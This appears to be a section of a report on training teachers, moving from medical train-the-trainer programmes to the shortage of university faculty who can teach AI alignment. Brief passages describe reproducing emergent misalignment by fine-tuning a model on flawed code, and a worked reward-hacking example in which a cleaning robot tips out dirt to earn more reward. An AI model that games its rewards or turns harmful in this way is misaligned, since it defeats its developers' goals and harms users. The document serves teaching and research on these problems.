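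The San Francisco school pays for the teaching itself. Nearly all of its trained faculty go on to teach, but this is weak evidence for the effect of money because the school also made teaching a duty. A hospital that required teaching without paying for it might get the same rate for a while, but with worse teaching and more resignations.

Lessons Learnt shows that unpaid teaching can work when there is very little of it. The doctors who took part led about one session every eight months. Even then, Ahmed-Drake lists the "competing interests of faculty" among the programme's challenges. San Francisco's coaches teach far more, and probably few doctors would do that much unpaid.

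Paid time seems most important where teaching is frequent or takes a lot of preparation. A department can probably do without it for an occasional hour with a prepared format. Protected time was more common among the hospital teams that succeeded, which fits this pattern because they had to organise a whole training project. But hospitals that protect time for teaching probably value it in other ways too, which may also have helped those teams succeed.

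### Letters of support and promises to run a course

TeamSTEPPS is an American programme that teaches teamwork and communication to health care staff. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) developed it with the US Department of Defense. The programme relies on "master trainers", who take a course and then train their colleagues. AHRQ's *Assessing the Impact of the National Implementation of TeamSTEPPS Master Training Program* (2015) explains how the agency chose them. Organisations applied as teams, and had to assess their own readiness and supply a letter of support from the chief executive or an equivalent leader. Tulane University tells trainers that someone will eventually resist the change, and that they need to know their leaders will back them when this happens.

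By 2015, AHRQ had trained more than 5,000 people, but it doesn't seem to have published the share who went on to train others. In 2011 it completed an evaluation based on more than 1,500 participants, but it reports only that the programme had spread and that many kinds of organisation used its tools.

By an early count, the Department of Defense had prepared about 1,500 trainers and coaches, who had trained just over 5,000 staff, or a little more than three each. That is low for a programme that depends on its trainers, though some may only just have started. The average also doesn't show how many trainers went on to teach. It would be the same if every trainer had taught three or four people, or if a third had taught ten each and the rest had taught nobody.

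Individual hospitals have done much better. Two nurses and two doctors from a Norwegian surgical ward took the master course in the United States, then led six hours of team training for the ward's health professionals (*Patients' Perceptions of Quality of Care*). The session was compulsory, took place during working hours and covered all 41 front-line staff (*A complex teamwork intervention in a surgical ward in Norway*). In an American children's heart surgery programme, seven people took the course, then led one-hour sessions over six months for units with several hundred staff in total (*Improved Teamwork and Implementation of Clinical Pathways*).

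Master trainers can reach a whole ward when its leaders put the training in the timetable. But these accounts can't show how often that happens, because a hospital whose trainers came home and didn't teach has little to report. It is also hard to separate the effect of the leaders' support from the effect of scheduled time, since the leaders provided that time.

A promise to run a particular course may do more than a letter. *Evaluating a train-the-trainer approach for improving capacity for evidence-based decision making* (Yarber, Brownson and colleagues, 2015) cites two earlier programmes, one on disaster preparedness and one on preventing HIV around birth, in which only 20% of the people trained went on to train others. The programme it evaluates taught American public health staff to use research evidence, and accepted only states that agreed to repeat the course at least once in the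 following year, with local trainers. Nine of the ten states trained between 2010 and 2015 had repeated the course, six of them at least twice.

The 90% is a share of states and the 20% is a share of people, so the two are not comparable. Each state had 25 to 40 people in the original course. If 30 people attended and six of them taught the repeat, the state would count as a success even though only 20% of its attendees went on to teach. But the funders got the courses they wanted. They also paid a contractor to help, and the original instructors watched each state's new trainers teach their first repeat and gave them feedback, so the promise was not the only thing that helped.

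The Michigan version of Teaching for Quality shows why it matters what participants promise. They promised to put in the time for a project, and most finished one, but only about half of the projects concerned teaching. Participants in the American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Master Training* now finish by developing a rollout plan. An organiser who wanted more than a plan could withhold the certificate until the participant had taught a session.

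### Whether experience gets people into the classroom

Some of the chronic fatigue trainers lacked confidence because they had seen few patients with the illness. One reported, "I felt I was talking about something I really did not know about." Others worried about questions from experienced clinicians. A professor who has never worked in a chemical plant might feel much the same when teaching a student who has just interned at one.

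Yet the doctors at those workshops were less likely than the other participants to go on to teach. Only seven of the 31 (23%) led a session, compared with 21 of the 46 or so others (about 46%). The doctors were probably at least as experienced as the nurses and physician assistants, but their colleagues were a harder audience. Trainers found nurses and students more receptive than physicians, who were more likely to doubt that the illness was real.

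Inexperienced faculty can also start teaching quite quickly. At Sonstein and Hommel's two-hour Texas workshop, six of the 19 participants who described their experience had never worked in quality improvement. Participants spent much of the time criticising an imaginary trainee's project, from its stated aim to its measures and proposed changes, which is close to what a project mentor does.

The median test score rose from 36% to 77% a month after the workshop, then fell to 57% after six months, losing about half of the gain. Confidence, however, rose. Before the workshop, 11 of 17 people had no confidence in their ability to build teaching materials. After six months, none of the nine who replied felt that way.

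All nine participants who replied had used the training. Four had started or helped to run a project, four had mentored learners, and three had changed an existing curriculum, with some doing more than one. If none of the others did anything, 39% of the 23 participants used the training and 13% changed a curriculum. Sonstein and Hommel suspect that the people who replied were the most engaged, so the true rates may not be much higher than that, and the typical participant may have forgotten more than the test scores suggest.

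At Lessons Learnt, by contrast, median scores kept rising after the course, perhaps because the doctors were using what they had learned. The tests were different, so this comparison is weak. But if people remember what they use, faculty should train shortly before they teach, as San Francisco's coaches do.

Most of those coaches started with no training in improvement, yet nearly all taught. Practical experience probably matters more for how well people teach than for whether they teach, but almost none of these programmes measured how well anyone taught.

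### How much volunteers explain

Nearly all of these programmes trained volunteers, so self-selection may have raised the share who went on to teach. At Lessons Learnt, for example, the published figures can't show whether the first recruits taught more because they were keener or because they had more sessions to lead.

Training can also go to people who would have taught anyway. The three busiest chronic fatigue trainers were already teaching at universities, and most of the doctors at the Quality and Safety Educators Academy already taught the subject or had a formal role in education. Hospital teams with time, money and high expectations may have been planning a training project before the federal agency offered to pay for one.

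But enthusiasm can't be the whole explanation. The chronic fatigue trainers had also volunteered and given up two days to attend, and eleven of them had the illness or knew someone who did, yet nearly two-thirds never taught a session. Self-selection could explain the gap between them and the doctors at Lessons Learnt only if the doctors were far keener, and there is no obvious reason to think they were. A simpler explanation is that the doctors had a teaching slot waiting for them, though their less contested subject may also have helped.

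People may also volunteer because they want to learn the subject, with little interest in teaching it. *Training of the trainer for health professionals*, an account of a course for Tanzanian emergency doctors, reports that most arrived hoping to improve their own disaster response skills, not to become trainers. The organisers collected no follow-up data and now propose to contact participants after three and six months. Asking applicants what they planned to teach, and to whom, would have revealed the mismatch before the course began.

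None of the programmes in the table forced unwilling faculty to train as teachers. A department that wants every professor to teach some safety would have to include the unwilling ones, so its follow-through rate would probably be no higher than the rate among volunteers.

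## The shortage of machine-learning faculty who can teach alignment

Medicine and chemical engineering had surveys, though imperfect ones, of how many departments taught safety and how many lacked people to teach it. Nobody appears to have counted the universities that offer an alignment course, or asked machine-learning professors whether they could teach one. The evidence on alignment consists of partial lists, instructors' accounts of their own courses, and good statistics on computer science faculty in general.

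### Courses and their teachers

University courses on alignment are very new. *About This Course*, written for a graduate course in early 2024, says that this was, to the instructor's knowledge, the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course. Three of the other four had started in the previous six months.

There are more safety courses now. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) lists courses at Stanford, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, among others. Harvard, a master's programme in Paris and Tan and colleagues' own course in Japan bring the total to at least seven universities. The true number is surely higher, since the paper gives examples rather than a full count.

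A count would also depend on what qualifies. Carnegie Mellon's course is about trustworthy machine learning, including privacy and poisoned training data, and may not cover much alignment. One commenter on the 2023 post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* warned that academics often use "AI safety" for more immediate problems, such as stopping a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

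Data on degrees don't show how much alignment universities teach. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (*Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, 2026) searched the websites of 569 American universities, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. They found 73 AI majors in April 2026, up from 62 in January. Of the 66 whose requirements they could analyse, more than a third required a course in AI ethics. But an ethics course might spend three weeks on alignment or none, and Muzny and colleagues did not catalogue individual optional courses, where most alignment teaching probably takes place.

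Some of the teachers are professors. Hazan's *Teaching* lists a Princeton seminar on AI safety and alignment from autumn 2023. Zhang, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, recommends a graduate course that Peter Henderson taught at Princeton in spring 2025.

Students do much of the rest of the teaching. They run Berkeley's course, and at MIT the student group MAIA offers an eight-week reading group. Experienced teaching assistants lead its small sections, and there is no work between meetings. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) sets out the curriculum. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes an eight-week course that students ran for about nine people in Christchurch, New Zealand, using readings from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety outside universities.

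Student groups can achieve a lot. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that at least 15 members of their group found jobs or other positions in AI safety that year. But a student who starts leading sessions in the second year of a four-year degree can lead them for at most three years before graduating, so a group has to keep training new teachers just to stay the same size.

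### What machine-learning professors know

The closest surveys are about the use of AI in teaching and coursework, not whether faculty can teach alignment. In *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), 31% of faculty were very confident in their knowledge of AI tools for teaching data science and 23% were not confident. The percentages are all multiples of one-thirteenth, so probably only 13 faculty responded. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) includes a survey of 169 computing faculty about how they deal with students who use AI.

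Ithaka S+R's *AI Skills for the Workforce* asked American undergraduate instructors about a group of skills called "AI safety, ethics, and governance", but Ithaka S+R's *AI Skills for College Graduates* explains that these are skills a typical non-technical employee would need. A professor could teach all of them without knowing anything about reward misspecification, in which developers train a system to maximise a measure that differs from what they want.

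A more useful survey would put questions like these to machine-learning faculty:

1. How many hours did you spend on alignment in each course you taught last year?
2. Have you ever reproduced an alignment experiment or run one of your own?
3. In this experiment, a model appears to deceive its users. What else could explain the result?
4. If you don't teach alignment, is the main reason a lack of knowledge, a lack of time, a full timetable, or doubt that the subject deserves a place?
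5. Would you teach a prepared two-hour session next term?

The third question tests knowledge directly, so it would identify overconfident professors. The fourth is probably the most important, because lack of time may be the bigger obstacle here, as it was in American medical schools, and training can't fix that.

The survey would not have to be large. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that at least 900 tenure-track professors in the United States could supervise doctoral research in AI. A researcher could pick 200 of them at random and keep writing to them until most had replied. Ithaka S+R invited 28,200 instructors, hoping for 500 responses. Using that approach for alignment would risk the same bias as the survey of plant workshop participants.

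### Too few teachers of AI, or too few of alignment

A department may have too few people who can teach AI, or it may have plenty but none who know alignment. Most published data are about the general shortage of AI faculty.

CSET tried to explain that shortage, using computer science as a stand-in for AI. Between 2011 and 2020, enrolment in the departments it studied tripled, from about 61,000 students to 182,000, while the number of faculty grew by only 43%. Many people blamed companies for poaching professors. CSET doubted that this was the main cause, for three reasons:

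- Industry accounted for only 11% to 18% of faculty departures each year, with no significant rise since 2003.
- Departments were still filling 70% to 80% of their tenure-track openings, about the same as before companies began investing heavily in AI.
- AI posts were not unusually hard to fill. In 2019, AI and related specialties made up about 18% of openings but 26% of hires.

It concluded that universities had probably created too few posts, perhaps because they could not afford more.

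Newer figures mostly support this. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, only 7.5% of the faculty who left their departments in 2025 went to industry, while 39% retired and 38% moved to another academic job. Departments filled 78% of their openings for assistant professors. The most common reason a post of any kind stayed empty was that candidates had turned it down (46%), and only 21% of responses cited a lack of suitable candidates. Nobody recorded where those candidates went. Some presumably joined companies, so universities may lose more people to industry through refused offers than through resignations.

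The student boom has also ended, at least for now. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that the number of new computer science students fell by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15.0% for doctorates. Fewer students would ease the general shortage of teachers, but they also bring in less money, which could make it harder to pay for a new post in alignment.

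Studies of AI researchers suggest that industry matters more. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises research that tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019, and moves out of academia sped up after 2017. The best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in academia.

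The Information reported in July 2026 that professors were leaving leading universities for AI companies at a faster rate that year, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave in March.

These reports are compatible with the national figures, because a professor on leave may not count as a departure and a few dozen famous professors barely change an average across all of computer science. Losing them could affect alignment much more. Koyejo and Li both study how to make machine learning trustworthy, which is close to alignment, and a university with only one such professor can lose its course on the subject when that person leaves.

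CSET's analysis is therefore a better guide to the general shortage than to the shortage of alignment teachers. More faculty posts would help with class sizes, but a department could fill them all with specialists in other areas, such as computer vision.

### Materials that other instructors can use

The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. It is the best-documented attempt to help other universities start their own. The head teaching assistant wrote *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* for people who want to start one, and shared the assignments and grading rubrics. The syllabus and recordings are also public.

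About 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took the course. To get in, they had to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later, the students reproduced another paper's main result with a small variation of their own, and they finished with a research project.

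Computing was cheap. Barak reimbursed each group for up to about $50 on the first project and $500 on the last, and most students used much less. With about 23 groups, the course could have spent at most around $12,700.

Skilled staff were harder to find. The course had one professor and four teaching assistants, but most groups took their projects to the head assistant, who knew the most about AI safety. One student complained that this assistant had devised the assignments while the rest of the staff were "rather tuned-out". Harvard depended heavily on one assistant, so a smaller university may struggle to find anyone qualified.

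In its official evaluation, the course received an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 from 35 students, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). Feedback on students' work was rated lower, at 3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68, as one would expect if too few people could comment on the projects. These ratings measure only students' reactions (Kirkpatrick level 1), and the students had competed for a place.

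Tan and colleagues' course needed less technical help. They taught 35 students over seven weeks with no programming, and brought in outside speakers for three sessions, two of them on alignment. Of the 19 students who answered a survey, 84% were satisfied, but two said they had not learned to reason about safety and ethics at all. Students wanted short demonstrations and a better balance between guest talks and work on cases.

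Other groups have written materials for any instructor to use. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* explains that the course includes lectures, readings and assignments to make it easier for universities to adopt. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) publishes a free textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, with guides for discussion leaders, and offers to help design courses. Instructors have also begun to write about how to teach the subject. In *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, someone about to teach a course for the fourth time warns that students may conclude that disaster is inevitable, and suggests showing them how much work on the problem is under way.

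Few professors seem to use the Atlas for a degree course. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists 33 past and current courses that have used it. Most are bootcamps or are run by local volunteer and student groups. Only two are clearly part of a degree, both in the same Paris master's programme. The list probably misses some courses, since a professor can download a chapter without telling anyone, but it suggests that free materials reach volunteers more easily than faculty.

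Machine-learning professors also seem to have no workshops, like the chemical plant ones, where they could spend a few days learning how to teach alignment. The nearest equivalent is a National Humanities Center project, described in *AI Toolkit* (2025), that brought together faculty from fifteen institutions in 2021. They spent two years developing AI ethics courses and first taught them in 2023–24. Courses at five of the institutions used a ready-made exercise on neural networks, which each professor could copy and change.

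Funding may be available for something similar in alignment. A grantmaker commenting on the Harvard account said they might help with administrative costs for faculty and graduate students who wanted to run a version of the course elsewhere. There seem to be no figures on how many have taken up the offer.

### Philosophers in computer science courses

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, a well-known example of co-teaching in computing, has sent philosophers into existing computer science courses since 2017. A philosopher, often a doctoral student or a recent graduate, works with the professor to find an ethical question in the technical material, then teaches a session on it. In a machine-learning course, students who have just learned to build a classifier might discuss what would make its decisions fair.

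This arrangement avoids two of the obstacles that chemical engineers met. The session fits into an existing course, so the department doesn't need a new slot in the timetable. The professor also doesn't have to master a second subject, though one who attends the session may learn some of it.

A philosopher could teach part of alignment, such as what a system should do when its developer and its user want different things. Few philosophers could explain how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. A department would need a visiting technical researcher to teach that, perhaps a doctoral student who gives the same session in several courses.

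Philosophers who specialise in AI are also in short supply. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes "exploding demand" for them in an otherwise bleak job market. But the Harvard arrangement does not depend entirely on specialists, because the computer scientist can supply the technical knowledge.

The University of Texas at Austin did something similar on a larger scale with a course for the whole university, described in *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025). A different lecturer taught each topic, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson taught the session on alignment and existential threats. This format lets one expert teach alignment to a large audience, but only for an hour or so.

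### Practitioners with decades left to work

Alignment has almost no retired practitioners. Hardly anyone has worked on it for as long as Ray Mentzer worked in industry before he began to teach, and most of those who have are still working on it. A department that wants to hire a retired alignment practitioner with that much experience may have to wait until the 2040s.

The best reply is that practitioners can teach without retiring first. Barak works part-time at OpenAI and part-time at Harvard. *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) reports that, by late September 2025, he had also confirmed seven guest lecturers from outside OpenAI. Four worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and three at the independent research organisations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

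Most professors don't have Barak's contacts. The head assistant agreed that those contacts contributed to the course's success, but thought a similar course could work well with less famous speakers. Another commenter on Barak's post said that people in this field often agree to speak when a stranger emails them. That is encouraging, but researchers who agree to speak at Harvard may turn down other universities if dozens of them ask.

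Current employees also have a stronger conflict of interest than retired ones. Barak acknowledged the problem and tried to invite a range of speakers, but found OpenAI speakers easier to get. One student wrote that the course took "current industry work on AI safety as gospel", and that recording nearly every class for YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Chemical companies that host professors have a similar interest in looking good. A department could partly address this by giving students time to criticise each guest lecture after the speaker has left.

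Many of the people with the most relevant experience are also young and work for a few companies. Data summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute put the median age of AI researchers at 37 in industry and 42 in academia. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026), an article on the same research, reports that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones, and that about 70% of those who moved were still at companies five years later. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, told The Information that most colleagues who had gone to AI laboratories on leave would probably stay there because it is hard to give up the computing power.

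But up to 30% of those who moved to industry had left it within five years, and some of them presumably returned to universities. Computer science departments hired 55 people from industry in 2025, 13% of the new hires whose origin they reported. At least 15 became teaching professors, who mostly teach and so have less need for a company's computers. Hiring young people also helps if the university can keep them, because someone who starts teaching alignment at 35 could do so for 30 years.

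Universities also have young experts among their doctoral students, and Harvard's course relied on one. But doctoral students leave after a few years, and the professor who stays may have learned little from them unless the two taught together.

### Lectures that go out of date

A professor who learned in 1990 how to calculate a leak can still teach the method today, but a lecture on alignment can be out of date within a year. In September 2025, Barak gave a class on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anyone teaching from the 2025 lecture would have had to revise it midway through the autumn term.

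A workshop could therefore train a professor well and still leave them with outdated slides. Frequent revision also adds to the professor's workload. If a third of a course's 12 sessions need four hours of new preparation each year, that is 16 hours of work in addition to teaching.

But some of the material lasts longer. In the same class, Barak's students wrote their own specifications. That exercise works with any version of the document, because students still have to decide what a model should do when a user asks for something its developer has forbidden. Reward misspecification will probably remain worth teaching as long as people train systems with rewards. A course could put such ideas in the lectures and use recent papers for the student presentations, which change every year anyway.

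Instructors can also share the work of updating reading lists. A hundred professors searching separately will mostly find the same new readings, so one group that revised a common list each summer would save nearly all of that effort. MIT's student group already has a summer 2026 curriculum. Barak's students at Harvard didn't seem to mind new material, and one praised him for assigning papers published the same week.

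### Practice without a plant

Machine-learning professors have one large advantage over chemical engineers. They can try out many of the field's methods in their own offices.

They can also teach some of it with what they already know. Suppose a professor is explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a total reward. Rewards that come later count for less, because the total multiplies each one by 0.99 for every step of delay. A cleaning robot gets one point for each unit of dirt it picks up. If it picks up ten units in its first ten steps and then stops, its total is:

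1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.6

Now suppose the robot learns to tip the dirt out and pick it up again, scoring a point every second step for ever:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The robot that keeps making a mess scores five times as much as the one that cleans the floor and stops. Students can try to repair the reward, for example by subtracting a point for each unit the robot tips out, and then look for the next loophole. The exercise takes ten minutes in a course that already covers the formula, much like the leak example in a fluid mechanics class.

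To see what a trained language model will do, which the formula does not show, the professor can download an open model (one with published weights) and reproduce the emergent misalignment result that Harvard's students started with. The professor would train a copy of the model on flawed code, ask the original and the copy the same 50 questions unrelated to code, and compare the answers. A second copy, trained on good code, would show whether the flaws caused the change or whether any extra training would have had the same effect.

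Machine-learning professors can make a model fail and study the result, but a chemical engineering professor cannot let a reactor overheat to see what happens. A workshop on alignment would therefore not need a host company, and could spend its time on experiments that professors then repeat with their own students.

A professor who works only with published papers and open models never sees how often a company's monitoring raises false alarms, or what its staff do when a test goes badly the week before a release. An engineer who has run a chemical plant knows the equivalent facts about valves and cooling jackets from experience. Guest lecturers from AI companies could teach some of what the professor misses, as far as their employers let them.

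But professors can do useful work from outside. The head assistant at Harvard observed that many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and thought academics were well placed to find out when such results fail to hold. A professor who spends a summer checking one of these results would gain practice, a possible publication and an assignment for the autumn. AI coding tools have made such checks quicker. The head assistant worried that these tools might soon make replication too easy to test students well, but they would also help a busy professor get started.
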